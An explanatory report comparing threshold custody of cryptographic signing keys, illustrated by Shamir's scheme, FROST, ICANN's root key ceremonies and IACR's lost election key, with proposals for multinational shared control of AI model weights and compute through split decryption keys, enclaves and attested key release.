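# Shared custody of signing keys compared with shared control of AI model weights and compute

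## What is being shared: signing keys, model weights and computing power

Shared custody means that several people or organisations hold something in common so that none of them can use it alone. It is most developed for signing keys. A signing key is a secret number used to produce digital signatures, which anyone can check with a matching public key. The key at the root of the internet's naming system is a well-known example. Some proposals for joint control of advanced AI apply the same idea to model weights and compute. Weights are the learned numbers that, with the program that runs them, make up an AI model. Compute is the chips, networks, buildings and power used to train and run models.

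Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes sharing control of model weights and computing power among several countries. Forethought, a research organisation, uses "AGI" for AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The plan lists nine possible founding states, led by the United States. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding state a part, and decryption would need the consent of two thirds of them. It would also spread its data centres across the same countries, with half in the US, and give the leadership of every founding state access to kill switches. Both measures are meant to stop the US from taking full control once AGI exists. The author expects to be wrong on many of the specifics and proposes sharing the weights only "if technically feasible".

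The plan for the weights is a 6-of-9 threshold scheme, meaning that at least two thirds of the nine keyholders must act together. A keyholder is a person or body whose consent counts toward an approval, and a quorum is a group of keyholders large enough to meet the threshold. Cryptographers have known how to build such schemes since the 1970s. How much of their success with signing keys carries over to AI depends on what happens when the keys or weights are used, which is easiest to see with signing keys.

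### Signing keys

A computer signs a message by combining it with the private key to produce a short string of bits, the signature. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies several ways of doing this. A verifier then runs a different calculation on the message, the signature and the public key to learn who signed the message and whether anyone has altered it since. The public key corresponds to the private key, but nobody can work out the private key from it with today's computers.

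Organisations that depend on a signing key often keep it in a hardware security module (HSM). NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines this as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does cryptographic processing. The device receives messages and returns signatures without releasing the key, so someone who steals a signature cannot use it to make another.

Keeping a key in a single HSM still requires a good deal of trust. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes any single party with access to a key as a point of failure for confidentiality, integrity and availability. If that party is dishonest, it can sign anything, and if its equipment breaks, nobody can sign. Spare copies of the key help with breakdowns but make theft easier.

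Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, found a way to avoid that trade-off. He began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, whereas with Shamir's method each scientist holds one number.

### A secret split three ways

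This example of a 2-of-3 scheme uses small numbers and arithmetic modulo 17. Each step keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 20 becomes 3. Division also works. For example, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which becomes 1.

The secret is 5. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

The secret is the line's height at x = 0. The three keyholders get its heights at 1, 2 and 3:

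f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11, f(3) = 14

Suppose an opponent steals the first share and learns that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 8, a secret of 1 would require 7, and a secret of 16 would require 9. In general, a secret s requires the slope 8 − s modulo 17, so each of the 17 possible secrets fits the stolen share with exactly one slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 are equally likely, and the opponent knows no more about the secret than before the theft, even with a faster computer.

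Two shares fix the line. To get its height at zero, each keyholder's share is multiplied by a number that depends only on which keyholders take part, and the results are added. For keyholders 1 and 3 the multipliers are

- keyholder 1: 3 / (3 − 1) = 3/2 = 3 × 9 = 27 = 10 (mod 17)
- keyholder 3: 1 / (1 − 3) = 1/(−2) = 8 (mod 17)

and the secret comes back as 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which is 11 × 17 + 5, so 5.

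For a higher threshold k, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. Real schemes also use primes far larger than 17, and one common choice is slightly above 2²⁵².

Shamir also noted that the dealer can issue fresh shares without changing the secret by drawing a new line through it. With slope 11, the shares become 16, 10 and 4. A thief who took keyholder 1's old share last year and takes keyholder 3's new one today computes 10 × 8 + 8 × 4 = 112, which is 10 modulo 17, not the secret. Two stolen shares therefore reveal the secret only if they come from the same set.

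### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir illustrated his scheme with a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key. The signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir concluded that the machine needs no protection against inspection, because it contains nothing secret between cheques. But it holds the entire key while signing, so someone who tampers with it to keep the copy can sign cheques from then on without asking any executive.

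Threshold signing removes that moment. In the widely used family called Schnorr signatures, the secret enters the calculation only through a product, c × secret. Here c is a number called the challenge, which the signers compute from the message and some public values. Let c = 4. Keyholders 1 and 3 each multiply their own share by their own multiplier and by the challenge:

- keyholder 1: 10 × 8 × 4 = 320 = 14 (mod 17)
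- keyholder 3: 8 × 14 × 4 = 448 = 6 (mod 17)

The two keyholders send out 14 and 6, which add up to 20, or 3 modulo 17. Someone who held the whole secret would have computed 4 × 5 = 20, also 3. The keyholders get the same result without anyone putting the secret together, because multiplying a sum by c gives the same answer as multiplying each part by c and then adding.

The example above is unsafe because anyone who sees the total, 3, and knows that c is 4 can divide to get the secret, 5. Real schemes therefore mask each contribution with random values. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how. Each signer first draws two fresh random numbers and publishes a commitment to each, a value that fixes the number without revealing it. In the next round, the signer multiplies one of the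 random numbers by a factor that depends on the message, then adds the result and the other random number to the product of multiplier, share and challenge. If the keyholders above each used just one mask, say 9 and 15, they would send 6 and 4 instead of 14 and 6, for a total of 10. A verifier can use the commitments and the public key to confirm that this total is correct without learning the masks or the secret. The signers must then delete the masks, because using one twice can expose the key.

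The resulting signature passes the same check as one from a single key, so a verifier needs no new software. Ethereum IPTF, which publishes design patterns for institutions that use the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of a bank with a 2-of-3 policy across its compliance, operations and treasury departments. Operations asks to transfer some bonds, software checks the destination and amount, compliance approves, and two machines sign jointly. Key creation is also shared, so no dealer ever sees the whole key. This design is slower than using one HSM, because the machines must exchange several messages, and it costs more to run.

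Threshold signing spares honest keyholders from ever having to pool their shares, but a dishonest quorum, such as two colluding keyholders in a 2-of-3 scheme, could still pool theirs and work out the key. Keeping each share in its own HSM or similar device makes collusion harder. Threshold signing is also still being standardized. The FROST specification records the consensus of a research group and is not an official standard, and NIST held a third round of preview talks on candidate threshold schemes in September and October 2026.

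In Shamir's cheque machine, keyholders pool their shares to rebuild the secret key. Their consent governs the first use, but any later use depends on the machine that now holds the key. In FROST, keyholders compute with their shares separately, without rebuilding the key, so each new signature needs a quorum.

### Weights

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. It consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, which hold the user's input and the model's weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, states that this calculation needs full access to the weights. Ordinary processors can work only with plaintext (unencrypted) weights. Methods for computing on split weights exist, but inference is a vastly longer calculation than producing a signature and cannot be split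 as efficiently.

The objects also differ in size. A typical signing key takes up 32 bytes. A weight stored at 8 bits takes one byte, so a model with a trillion weights takes about one terabyte, about 31 billion times as much as the key. Published models follow the same arithmetic. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a model with 30 billion weights takes 29.0 gibibytes, or about 31 billion bytes, at 8 bits per weight and nearly twice that at 16. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 758 gigabytes for a model with 375 billion weights, or about two bytes each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights stored mostly at 4 bits, or roughly 1.4 terabytes.

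For fast inference, a model's weights must be in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplying. NVIDIA's widely used H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Ten would be needed just to hold the 758 gigabytes of K2-Horizon. A large model in use is spread over a rack of general-purpose machines, unlike a signing key, which fits in one small dedicated device.

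The size of model weights does little to prevent copying. Moonshot AI put the full Kimi K3 weights online for download on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Size has more effect on how they can be shared. Each of Shamir's shares is about as large as the secret, so splitting a terabyte among nine governments would make nine terabytes of shares. Encrypting the weights with a short key and splitting that key is far easier. The keyholders then share custody of about 32 bytes, which unlock the weights. Once a quorum has agreed, the machine that runs the model holds the decrypted weights, just as Shamir's machine held the cheque-signing key.

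The usual answer is to make that machine more trustworthy. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor whose memory is shielded from the machine's owner and operating system. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation requires it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that weights also pass through the memory of accelerators, so the shielding must cover those as well as the central processor. Some accelerators, including the H100, can now decrypt weights inside their own private memory.

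A distant keyholder needs to know that the enclave is real, so the hardware issues a signed statement identifying the device and the software it is running. This is called attestation. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model arrives encrypted, and a key-release service releases the decryption key only after the hardware and software have passed this check. Like an HSM, the enclave allows the secret to be used inside it but not read from outside. However, an HSM protects a few bytes and performs a few fixed operations, while the enclave has to protect the whole model while running a large body of software that changes often.

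### Computing power

Compute contains no secret to split. Nobody can copy a data centre over a network, which removes the worst problem with weights, but whoever physically controls the building can cut the power or lock the others out. Encryption does little to prevent this. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that enclaves should keep weights hidden from the people who run the machines, but that those people stay "trusted for availability", which means they can still switch the model off.

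Joint control of compute therefore means a shared right to start, stop or limit the machines. If any one of Forethought's nine founding states could throw the kill switch alone, stopping would be a 1-of-9 decision and continuing would need the constant agreement of all nine. A higher threshold for stopping protects the work against a single obstructive government but weakens the protection against the host country, which was the reason for the switches. Signing keys rarely force this choice so sharply. If keyholders fail to meet for a month, they produce no new signatures, but the old ones can remain valid, whereas a data centre that stands idle for a month loses that month's work.

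### Questions to put to any scheme

Five questions separate schemes that keep the strengths of threshold signing from those that only look like it.

1. Can the keyholders use the object without disclosing it, even to the machine that does the work? FROST meets this test and Shamir's cheque machine fails it.

2. Does each use need fresh consent? Governments that unlock a set of weights once may have approved, without meaning to, every request that anyone sends to the model afterwards.

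3. Can the keyholders replace a copy that someone has lost or stolen? The owner of a leaked signing key can make a new one and tell verifiers to reject the old. A stolen model goes on working whatever its owner announces.

4. What happens when keyholders refuse? Shamir already saw that a veto for every member can paralyse a group, and advised choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block. Even then a single refusal can spoil a signing session that has begun. In FROST every signer chosen for a session has to finish it, and if one drops out the others must start again with someone else. Ethereum IPTF treats refusal as the main remaining risk of shared custody, since an operator who will not co-sign can freeze a client's assets, and recommends an independent way out.

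5. Can witnesses check what the keyholders did? Anyone with the public key can verify a signature, and a log can record who approved and who declined. Neither reveals whether the signers understood what was in front of them. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers examine each message before contributing, so that they do not end up signing whatever they receive.

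## Running a key ceremony: the example of the internet's root signing key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. Its original design gave computers no way to detect forged answers, so engineers later added digital signatures through a set of extensions called DNSSEC. The signatures form a chain in which keys in the root zone, at the top of the system, authenticate the keys of .org and the other top-level domains, and those authenticate the keys below them. Software that checks the chain has to start from a key it already trusts, the root key signing key ("root key" for short).

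The root key signs only the short list of keys in use at the root. Another key on that list, the zone key, signs everything else in the root zone. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body that coordinates the DNS, looks after the root key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions. Verisign, an American company, holds the zone key and publishes the root zone. No one who helps control one key may help control the other.

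ICANN uses the root key only at key ceremonies, which are scripted, witnessed and recorded sessions in which people create, use or replace a key. It held the first ceremony for the root in 2010 and normally holds four a year. ICANN's *Inside the Room* (2026) points out that other critical organisations hold comparable events in secret, while ICANN usually streams its own live.

### From the request to the signatures

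The work begins at Verisign a month or two before the ceremony. Duane Wessels, an engineer there, describes the steps in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*. Verisign generates a file called the key signing request, which lists the public keys that the root will use during the next calendar quarter. The file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and gives a set of keys for each. Verisign sends the file to ICANN over an authenticated connection, and ICANN stores it until the ceremony.

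ICANN has two facilities for ceremonies, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each can do the whole job without the other. The root key sits inside an HSM in a safe, and the safe stands in a locked room. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to get the device out and working:

- a ceremony administrator, who leads the group through the script, and an internal witness, who open the safe room together
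- two safe security controllers, one from each of two pairs, who open the safes
- three of seven crypto officers, who bring the keys to safe deposit boxes inside one of the safes

The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet community with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Each officer's credential for activating the HSM is a smart card that stays in the officer's deposit box, inside a numbered, tamper-evident bag. In the mailing-list discussion *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Kisteleki (2020) quotes another participant as explaining that the box opens only with both the officer's key and the administrator's key.

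The administrator starts a laptop from a read-only DVD and connects it to the HSM. Neither machine is connected to an outside network. The officers' cards then go into the HSM one at a time, each with its PIN. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN to 11223344 for every card and publishes it, so the protection comes from the cards and the locks around them rather than from the PIN.

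Next the administrator plugs in a USB stick with Verisign's request. The signing program checks the file and displays a row for each of the nine slots, with its dates and the identifying numbers of its keys. It also calculates a checksum, a 256-bit number that would almost certainly differ if anyone had altered a single character of the file. Long numbers are easy to misread aloud, so the program turns each of the checksum's 32 bytes into a word. For the last quarter of 2022 the words began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative, who has shown identification and proof of employment, reads out the words calculated from Verisign's own copy, and everyone else compares them with the words on the screen.

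A match shows that the file in the room is the one Verisign sent, though not that the machine will sign what it displays. The administrator tells the program to go ahead, the HSM signs the nine sets of keys, and the program writes the results to a new file. ICANN sends that file to Verisign, usually the next day, and Verisign checks the signatures with the public half of the root key before using them.

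During the ceremony, witnesses initial the script and note the time of each step, and cameras record the room. Afterward the administrator copies the logs, leaving one copy with the equipment and taking another off site. ICANN keeps the logs on site for at least a year and archives them for at least ten more. An accounting firm with no ties to ICANN or Verisign audits the operation every year.

### What the thresholds split

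ICANN sets two main thresholds, neither of which involves splitting the root key itself. Three of the seven crypto officers must take part to activate the HSM, and five of the seven recovery key shareholders must take part to rebuild the storage master key. IANA's policy, updated in October 2025, contains the same numbers.

The 3-of-7 rule splits access to the HSM, which holds the whole root key even between ceremonies, whereas Shamir's cheque machine held its key only while signing. An attacker who broke the HSM open and read its memory would therefore have the root key without needing any officer, although the manufacturer designs the device to make this very hard. The HSM will use the root key once officers insert three cards. Its program, together with the safes and the people who guard them, prevents two officers from signing. With FROST, two officers out of seven would lack enough information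 to sign.

The 5-of-7 rule splits the storage master key, not the root key. ICANN keeps encrypted backups of the root key on smart cards at both facilities, and the storage master key decrypts them. Seven more volunteers each hold a share of that master key, in sealed bags kept in widely separated places. Five of them together could rebuild it, but they would have nothing to decrypt unless ICANN's staff brought out the backups. The staff cannot read the backups outside an HSM. A newer model of HSM uses a "domain key" in place of the master key, with the same 5-of-7 rule.

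The recovery shareholders have very little to do. A replacement HSM can normally get its keys from one that still works, so the shareholders are needed mainly if ICANN loses its working devices. A share could easily go missing unnoticed, and IANA requires a yearly inventory in which each shareholder proves they still have theirs.

### Why four sessions a year are enough

Getting seven or more people into a guarded room takes weeks of planning. The root zone changes too often to hold a ceremony for each change, and Verisign signs it daily. The arrangement works because the officers approve the keys that Verisign may use to sign the changes, not the changes themselves.

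Each of the nine signatures is valid for 21 days, and a new one takes effect every ten days. In the last quarter of 2022, for example, one ran from 1 to 22 October and the next from 11 October to 1 November. Verisign therefore has eleven days to switch to the new signature before the old one expires. The root's RSA signatures are 256 bytes each, so the nine for an ordinary quarter total 2,304 bytes, less than a page of text.

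The officers' consent is therefore narrow, and they give it in advance. They can see everything they are approving, which is nine rows of dates and key numbers in the same form every quarter. ICANN allows the root key to sign nothing else, apart from a signature proving that ICANN holds it. Once the ceremony is over, the officers have no further say until the next one, so they control only how long Verisign's authority lasts without renewal. If a false entry for .org were signed with Verisign's zone key halfway through the quarter, the officers would not have approved it and could not stop it.

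The finished signatures also need guarding. Someone who stole the zone key could keep using it with the signatures the HSM had already made for it, so ICANN keeps signatures for future periods confidential and lets none expire more than 180 days ahead.

The schedule leaves time to replace the root key if it is lost. A ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, so if ICANN discovered on the day of the ceremony that it had lost the key for good, Verisign would still have at least 33 days of valid signatures. ICANN has committed to publishing a new root key within 48 hours of discovering the loss and then giving the operators of DNS software at least 30 days to install it, which adds up to 32 days.

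### The safe that would not open

ICANN had to use some of that time in February 2020. A ceremony was due in El Segundo on the 12th, where ICANN planned to sign the keys for April to June. The locks on the two safes had reached the end of their supported life, so technicians began replacing them the day before. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) recounts that the first replacement went well, but the old lock on the second safe, which held one of the HSMs, failed when they tried to open it for the last time. According to an account published by RIPE Labs, the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move.

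For ten years ICANN had reserved the day after each ceremony as a standby and had never needed it, but this time the delay lasted more than a day. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the delay and said that DNS users would notice nothing and that the Virginia site could take over. Technicians began work on the Friday and drilled into the safe. They had it open on Saturday 15 February, and Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, told the community that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, late afternoon in California. It still took place 12 days before the deadline for the April quarter.

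The existing signatures kept working while the safe was shut, so the lock fault only delayed ICANN by a long weekend and ruined a safe door. Nobody outside the DNS community had much reason to notice. If ICANN had needed the root key every hour, the same fault would have been an emergency.

The drill also shows that a safe can make entry slow, loud and hard to hide, even though it cannot keep out an owner who controls the building and can hire a locksmith. IANA's stated aim is likewise to prevent "undetected" theft, tampering or unauthorised use.

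### The pandemic

The next ceremony was a harder test because travel had stopped by April 2020 and the officers could not attend. ICANN's options included holding the ceremony with only staff present, which its disaster plan allows. The Register (2020) reported that ICANN had also considered drilling out three deposit boxes to reach the cards.

ICANN chose a milder plan, in which four officers sent the keys to their deposit boxes to staff members who stood in for them. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) described the arrangement before the session on 23 April. ICANN also moved the ceremony from Virginia to California, where its staff were. Because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony could happen, it planned to sign nine months of keys instead of three.

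That required a change to the rules. IANA's change log lists an amendment dated 7 April 2020, sixteen days before the ceremony, on when ICANN may make extra signatures. Another in November covered how to store them and who must approve. Under the current rules, ICANN keeps the extra signatures and hands them to Verisign only when the last of them is within 180 days of expiring. Senior managers at both organisations must agree to the arrangement.

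In April 2020 the cards, the HSM and the 3-of-7 rule worked as before, but the protection was weaker. Normally an officer who sees something wrong can refuse to hand over a card. This time the people who would have had to refuse were employees of ICANN, the organisation the officers are there to check. The officers had consented by post to three quarters of signing at once. Their main protection was that ICANN had announced the change publicly and four of them had agreed to it.

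ICANN was less willing to improvise with a new root key. According to a timeline from NOG.fi, preparations stalled in 2020 and 2021 because the community's representatives could not travel, and face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, gives October 2026 as the scheduled end of the eventual replacement.

### An election lost with one key

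The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, had a worse failure in 2025. It elects its officers with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each holding part of the key material. Decrypting the result required all three, so that no two could work together to read individual votes or decide the outcome.

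One trustee in an IACR election permanently lost their key, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". IACR said that decrypting the result had become technically impossible, so it voided the election and ran a new one from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voters. The trustee resigned and was replaced. IACR also promised a written procedure for trustees and a change to a 2-of-3 threshold. The rerun seems to have produced a result, since IACR now lists a president for 2026 to 2028.

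The election's public page showed that two trustees had uploaded their parts of the decryption and the third had not. The page would have looked the same if the third trustee had refused, so a trustee who wanted to block the result could claim to have lost the key.

IACR lost a decryption key, which was worse than losing a signing key would have been. ICANN could replace a lost root key, and the signatures it had already made would stay valid until they expired. IACR could only ask its members to vote again. If the encrypted data had been impossible to recreate, IACR would have had no remedy.

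### Resisting collusion and surviving loss

IACR had required all three trustees to decrypt the votes so that two could not collude. Under its new rule, any two can decrypt them. Readers of Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quickly noticed this weakness, and one suggested five trustees with a threshold of three.

A k-of-n scheme can withstand up to k − 1 dishonest keyholders, because they are one short of a quorum, and up to n − k missing ones, because the rest can still form a quorum. These two limits add up to n − 1, so changing the threshold increases protection against either dishonest or missing keyholders and reduces protection against the other. Only adding keyholders increases the total.

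| Scheme | Dishonest keyholders it withstands | Missing keyholders it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| IACR's voided election, 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| IACR's new rule, 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The reader's suggestion, 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Activating the root key's HSM, 3 of 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Rebuilding the root's backup key, 5 of 7 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose that each keyholder has a 5% chance of being dishonest and, separately, a 5% chance of losing their share. If all 3 of 3 keyholders must take part, the chance that all are dishonest is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that a lost share prevents them from acting is 14%. If 2 of 3 are enough, each risk is about 0.7%. With 3 of 5, each falls to about 0.12%. Adding two keyholders takes little effort and reduces both risks, provided that they are as careful and honest as the first three.

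ICANN sensibly requires fewer people for the quarterly ceremony than for rebuilding the backup key. Officers fall ill and miss flights, so the ceremony has to be able to go ahead despite several absences. Rebuilding the backup key is rare and dangerous, and it can wait for a fifth person to arrive.

The 5% figure for dishonesty comes from ICANN, which states that, at this rate, the chance of finding a group able to get past its barriers is below one in a million. The officers alone provide much less protection than that, since the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 1 in 266. Also requiring a dishonest controller from each of the two pairs lowers the chance to about 1 in 28,000. Including the administrator and the witness brings it below one in a million, provided that no more than three people are eligible for each of those two roles.

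This calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's. The officers come from separate organisations, but the people in the other roles mostly work for ICANN or its affiliate, so an employer's instruction or a court order could reach all of them at once. Both facilities are in the United States. If the staff acted together, the only remaining barrier would be the officers, with a 1 in 266 chance that enough of them were dishonest, and in April 2020 the staff temporarily performed the officers' part as well. A government worried about American control of the root would find the public record more reassuring than the one-in-a-million figure.

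### What the ceremony secures, and on what conditions

The root key ceremony has kept its key in use since 2010, despite a broken safe and a pandemic. Its good properties depend on features of the root key that copying the procedure would not reproduce.

- The key stays where it is. This depends on its being small. A device the size of a book can hold it, do all the work that needs it and refuse to release it, and a backup fits on a smart card.

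- Every use needs several people in the same room. This depends on the use being rare. Four sessions a year are a reasonable thing to ask of volunteers, and four an hour would force ICANN to automate their consent.

- The keyholders can check what they are approving. This depends on the product being tiny and the same every time. Nine rows fit on a screen, and someone who has attended before would notice a tenth.

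- A delay does no immediate harm. For this, ICANN must be able to make the product ahead of time and store it. The price is that the keyholders cannot take back what they have already signed.

- A bad result is hard to pass off as a good one. This depends on outsiders who verify it. Verisign checks the signatures when they arrive, and DNS software around the world checks them again every day with a public key that anyone can download. They would all reject a faulty signature. They would accept one that somebody had made with the real key at an unrecorded session, and for that danger the only defences are the seals, the logs and the people watching.

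## Splitting the key that unlocks encrypted weights

The most direct way to apply a key ceremony to AI is to encrypt the weights and hold the ceremony for the decryption key. ICANN's safes, smart cards and witnesses would protect a model's 32-byte key as well as they protect the root key, but they would not protect the weights once a machine has decrypted them.

Forethought's 6-of-9 plan to restrain the US relies on this idea, and its author suggests Shamir's method as one way to arrange it. The author also requires the plan to be "technically feasible". Splitting a key among nine states is routine, so feasibility depends mostly on what happens before and after the split.

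### Which states could unlock the weights

A 6-of-9 scheme prevents five dishonest keyholders from unlocking the weights and still works if three keyholders are missing. It is a strong check on the US alone but a much weaker one on the US with its closest allies, because five of the nine founding states belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Forethought chose them partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. If they acted together, they would need only one more state to unlock the weights, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could stop them only if all four refused.

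The key shares also don't match the project's voting rules. Releasing weights or deploying a model would require both two thirds of the votes, which depend on investment, and the agreement of two thirds of the founding states. The US would have 52% of the votes, so the others could never reach two thirds without it. But each state's share of the key counts equally, so any six of the other eight could decrypt the weights over American objections, in breach of the treaty.

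The designers could give the US a matching veto by splitting the key in two stages. They would choose two random-looking numbers that add up to the key, give one to the US, and split the other among the remaining eight states with a threshold of five. Decryption would then need the US and any five others. But if the US lost or withheld its number, nobody could decrypt the weights.

### From training to a running model

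An HSM can generate a signing key internally, so that nobody ever sees it. Creating model weights involves far more people and machines. Training spreads the weights over thousands of accelerators, often for months, and the machines regularly save copies in case something fails. Forethought would hire one or more AI companies to train the model. By the time anyone could encrypt the finished model, the company and the host country would have had many chances to copy it. Witnesses can watch an engineer encrypt a file, but they cannot confirm that no other copy exists. Training inside enclaves would reduce the number of people with access, but the project would have to plan for that from the start.

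This is a problem for the plan because its author worries about an American takeover just after the project creates AGI, when the machines that trained the model may still hold its weights unencrypted.

Once the weights are encrypted, the states need access to the file as well as their shares of the key. If the only copy sat in an American data centre, the US could not read it alone but could keep it from everyone else. Each state could store a full copy, but a one-terabyte model would then take nine terabytes in all. A commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a related essay, suggests giving the founders encrypted chunks of the weights instead. If the file were simply cut into nine pieces, any state could destroy the model by losing its piece. Erasure coding avoids this by adding enough redundancy that any six pieces can rebuild the file. Each piece would be about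 167 gigabytes, for a total of 1.5 terabytes.

To start the model, six states send their shares to a machine, which rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and loads the plaintext weights into the accelerators. The model can then answer requests. Deleting the key does not affect weights already in memory.

Encryption therefore protects stored copies, copies in transit and models that the project has switched off. A model in regular use is loaded nearly all the time, so a government that seized a data centre would probably find it running.

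### Consent to sign and consent to decrypt

In FROST, the message is part of the calculation, so a keyholder's contribution works only for that message. ICANN's officers can likewise approve nine signatures without enabling a tenth. A decryption key, by contrast, unlocks the weights for any use. Suppose six governments unlock a model for a week of safety tests. Whoever controls the decrypted weights can also produce any number of other outputs, retrain the model to drop its restrictions, or copy it and keep using it after the week ends. The governments can prohibit all this in their agreement, but splitting the key does not enforce those prohibitions once the weights are decrypted.

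Splitting the decryption key protects a model's weights only until they are decrypted. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for several organisations to fine-tune a model together on encrypted data, uses a scheme in which a quorum can decrypt without anyone forming the secret key. This would help if the nine states had several models to protect. They could encrypt each model with its own short key, encrypt all the short keys under one shared key, and open a single model without exposing the rest. But someone would still hold the decrypted model. IACR's trustees planned to publish the election result they decrypted, whereas the nine states need to keep the model secret even after decrypting it.

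*HE-OFT* also uses an operation called a key switch, which converts data encrypted under the shared key into data that only one chosen recipient can decrypt. A quorum of keyholders could use a similar operation to send a model's key to a particular machine without any of them seeing it. The keyholders would then need to know that the machine would use the key only as agreed.

### Releasing the key to an approved machine

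One option is to encrypt the weights with the public keys of the chips that will run them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors can then find out where all of a model's inference takes place by locating those chips. It also warns that someone with physical access could probably extract a chip's private key unless the manufacturer had substantially hardened the chip. Another limitation is that the keyholders consent only once, because after they encrypt the weights for a chip, they have nothing left to withhold from it.

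Alternatively, the keyholders can leave the key with a service that releases it only after attestation. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, such a service answers each request with a fresh random number, which the hardware must include in its signed statement so that an attacker can't replay an old one. The service withholds the key if the software or firmware is not on the approved list, if someone has switched off a security feature, or if the relevant certificates have been revoked.

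The Weight Custody Manifest is an attempt to turn this kind of exchange into an open standard. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside enclaves, released a preview of it in September 2026. OPAQUE designed it for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control.

The manifest itself is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software that may open them. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that two parties sign it: the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the service that releases the key, known as the key broker. The exchange then has four steps:

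1. The enclave asks the broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.

2. The hardware signs a statement that includes the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary public key belonging to the enclave. The measurement is a number calculated from the software, much like the checksum at ICANN's ceremony. The manifest can require a statement from the accelerator as well as the central processor.

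3. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to a hardware maker it trusts, that the certificates are still valid, that the challenge is fresh and that the manifest lists the measurement.

4. The broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.

If any check fails, the broker sends nothing. The temporary key protects against an attacker who forwards a valid statement from someone else's machine. The broker would accept the statement, but only the machine that produced it could decrypt the reply. The broker must also fix in advance which manifest it will follow, since an attacker could otherwise write and sign a more permissive one.

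### What OPAQUE's tests show

OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the standard, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the signatures on the manifest, the decision to release a key, the handling of the key afterwards and the records kept for models derived from the original. The company's own software passes all of them. Siddique also describes a simpler demonstration in which the broker released a key to software with an approved measurement, then withheld it when he changed the measurement.

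These results show that the program follows its own rules. Pogorelec explains that the public demonstration runs the broker and the enclave's part in one ordinary program, with made-up hardware statements and a placeholder instead of a real key. The 91 tests also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. A developer could use the tests to find mistakes in a new broker, but not to learn whether a particular machine keeps weights secret.

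OPAQUE ran the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the parts work together, but the trial still differs greatly from the case that matters to nine governments. A large model needs many accelerators at once, and the attacker might own the building, whereas everyone in the trial cooperated.

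Two weaknesses would remain even if every check worked. Someone who had extracted a chip's signing key could forge statements that the broker could not tell from real ones. The measurement also identifies the software without showing that it is safe. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, if the approved program includes a function that exports the weights, the enclave will run that function too.

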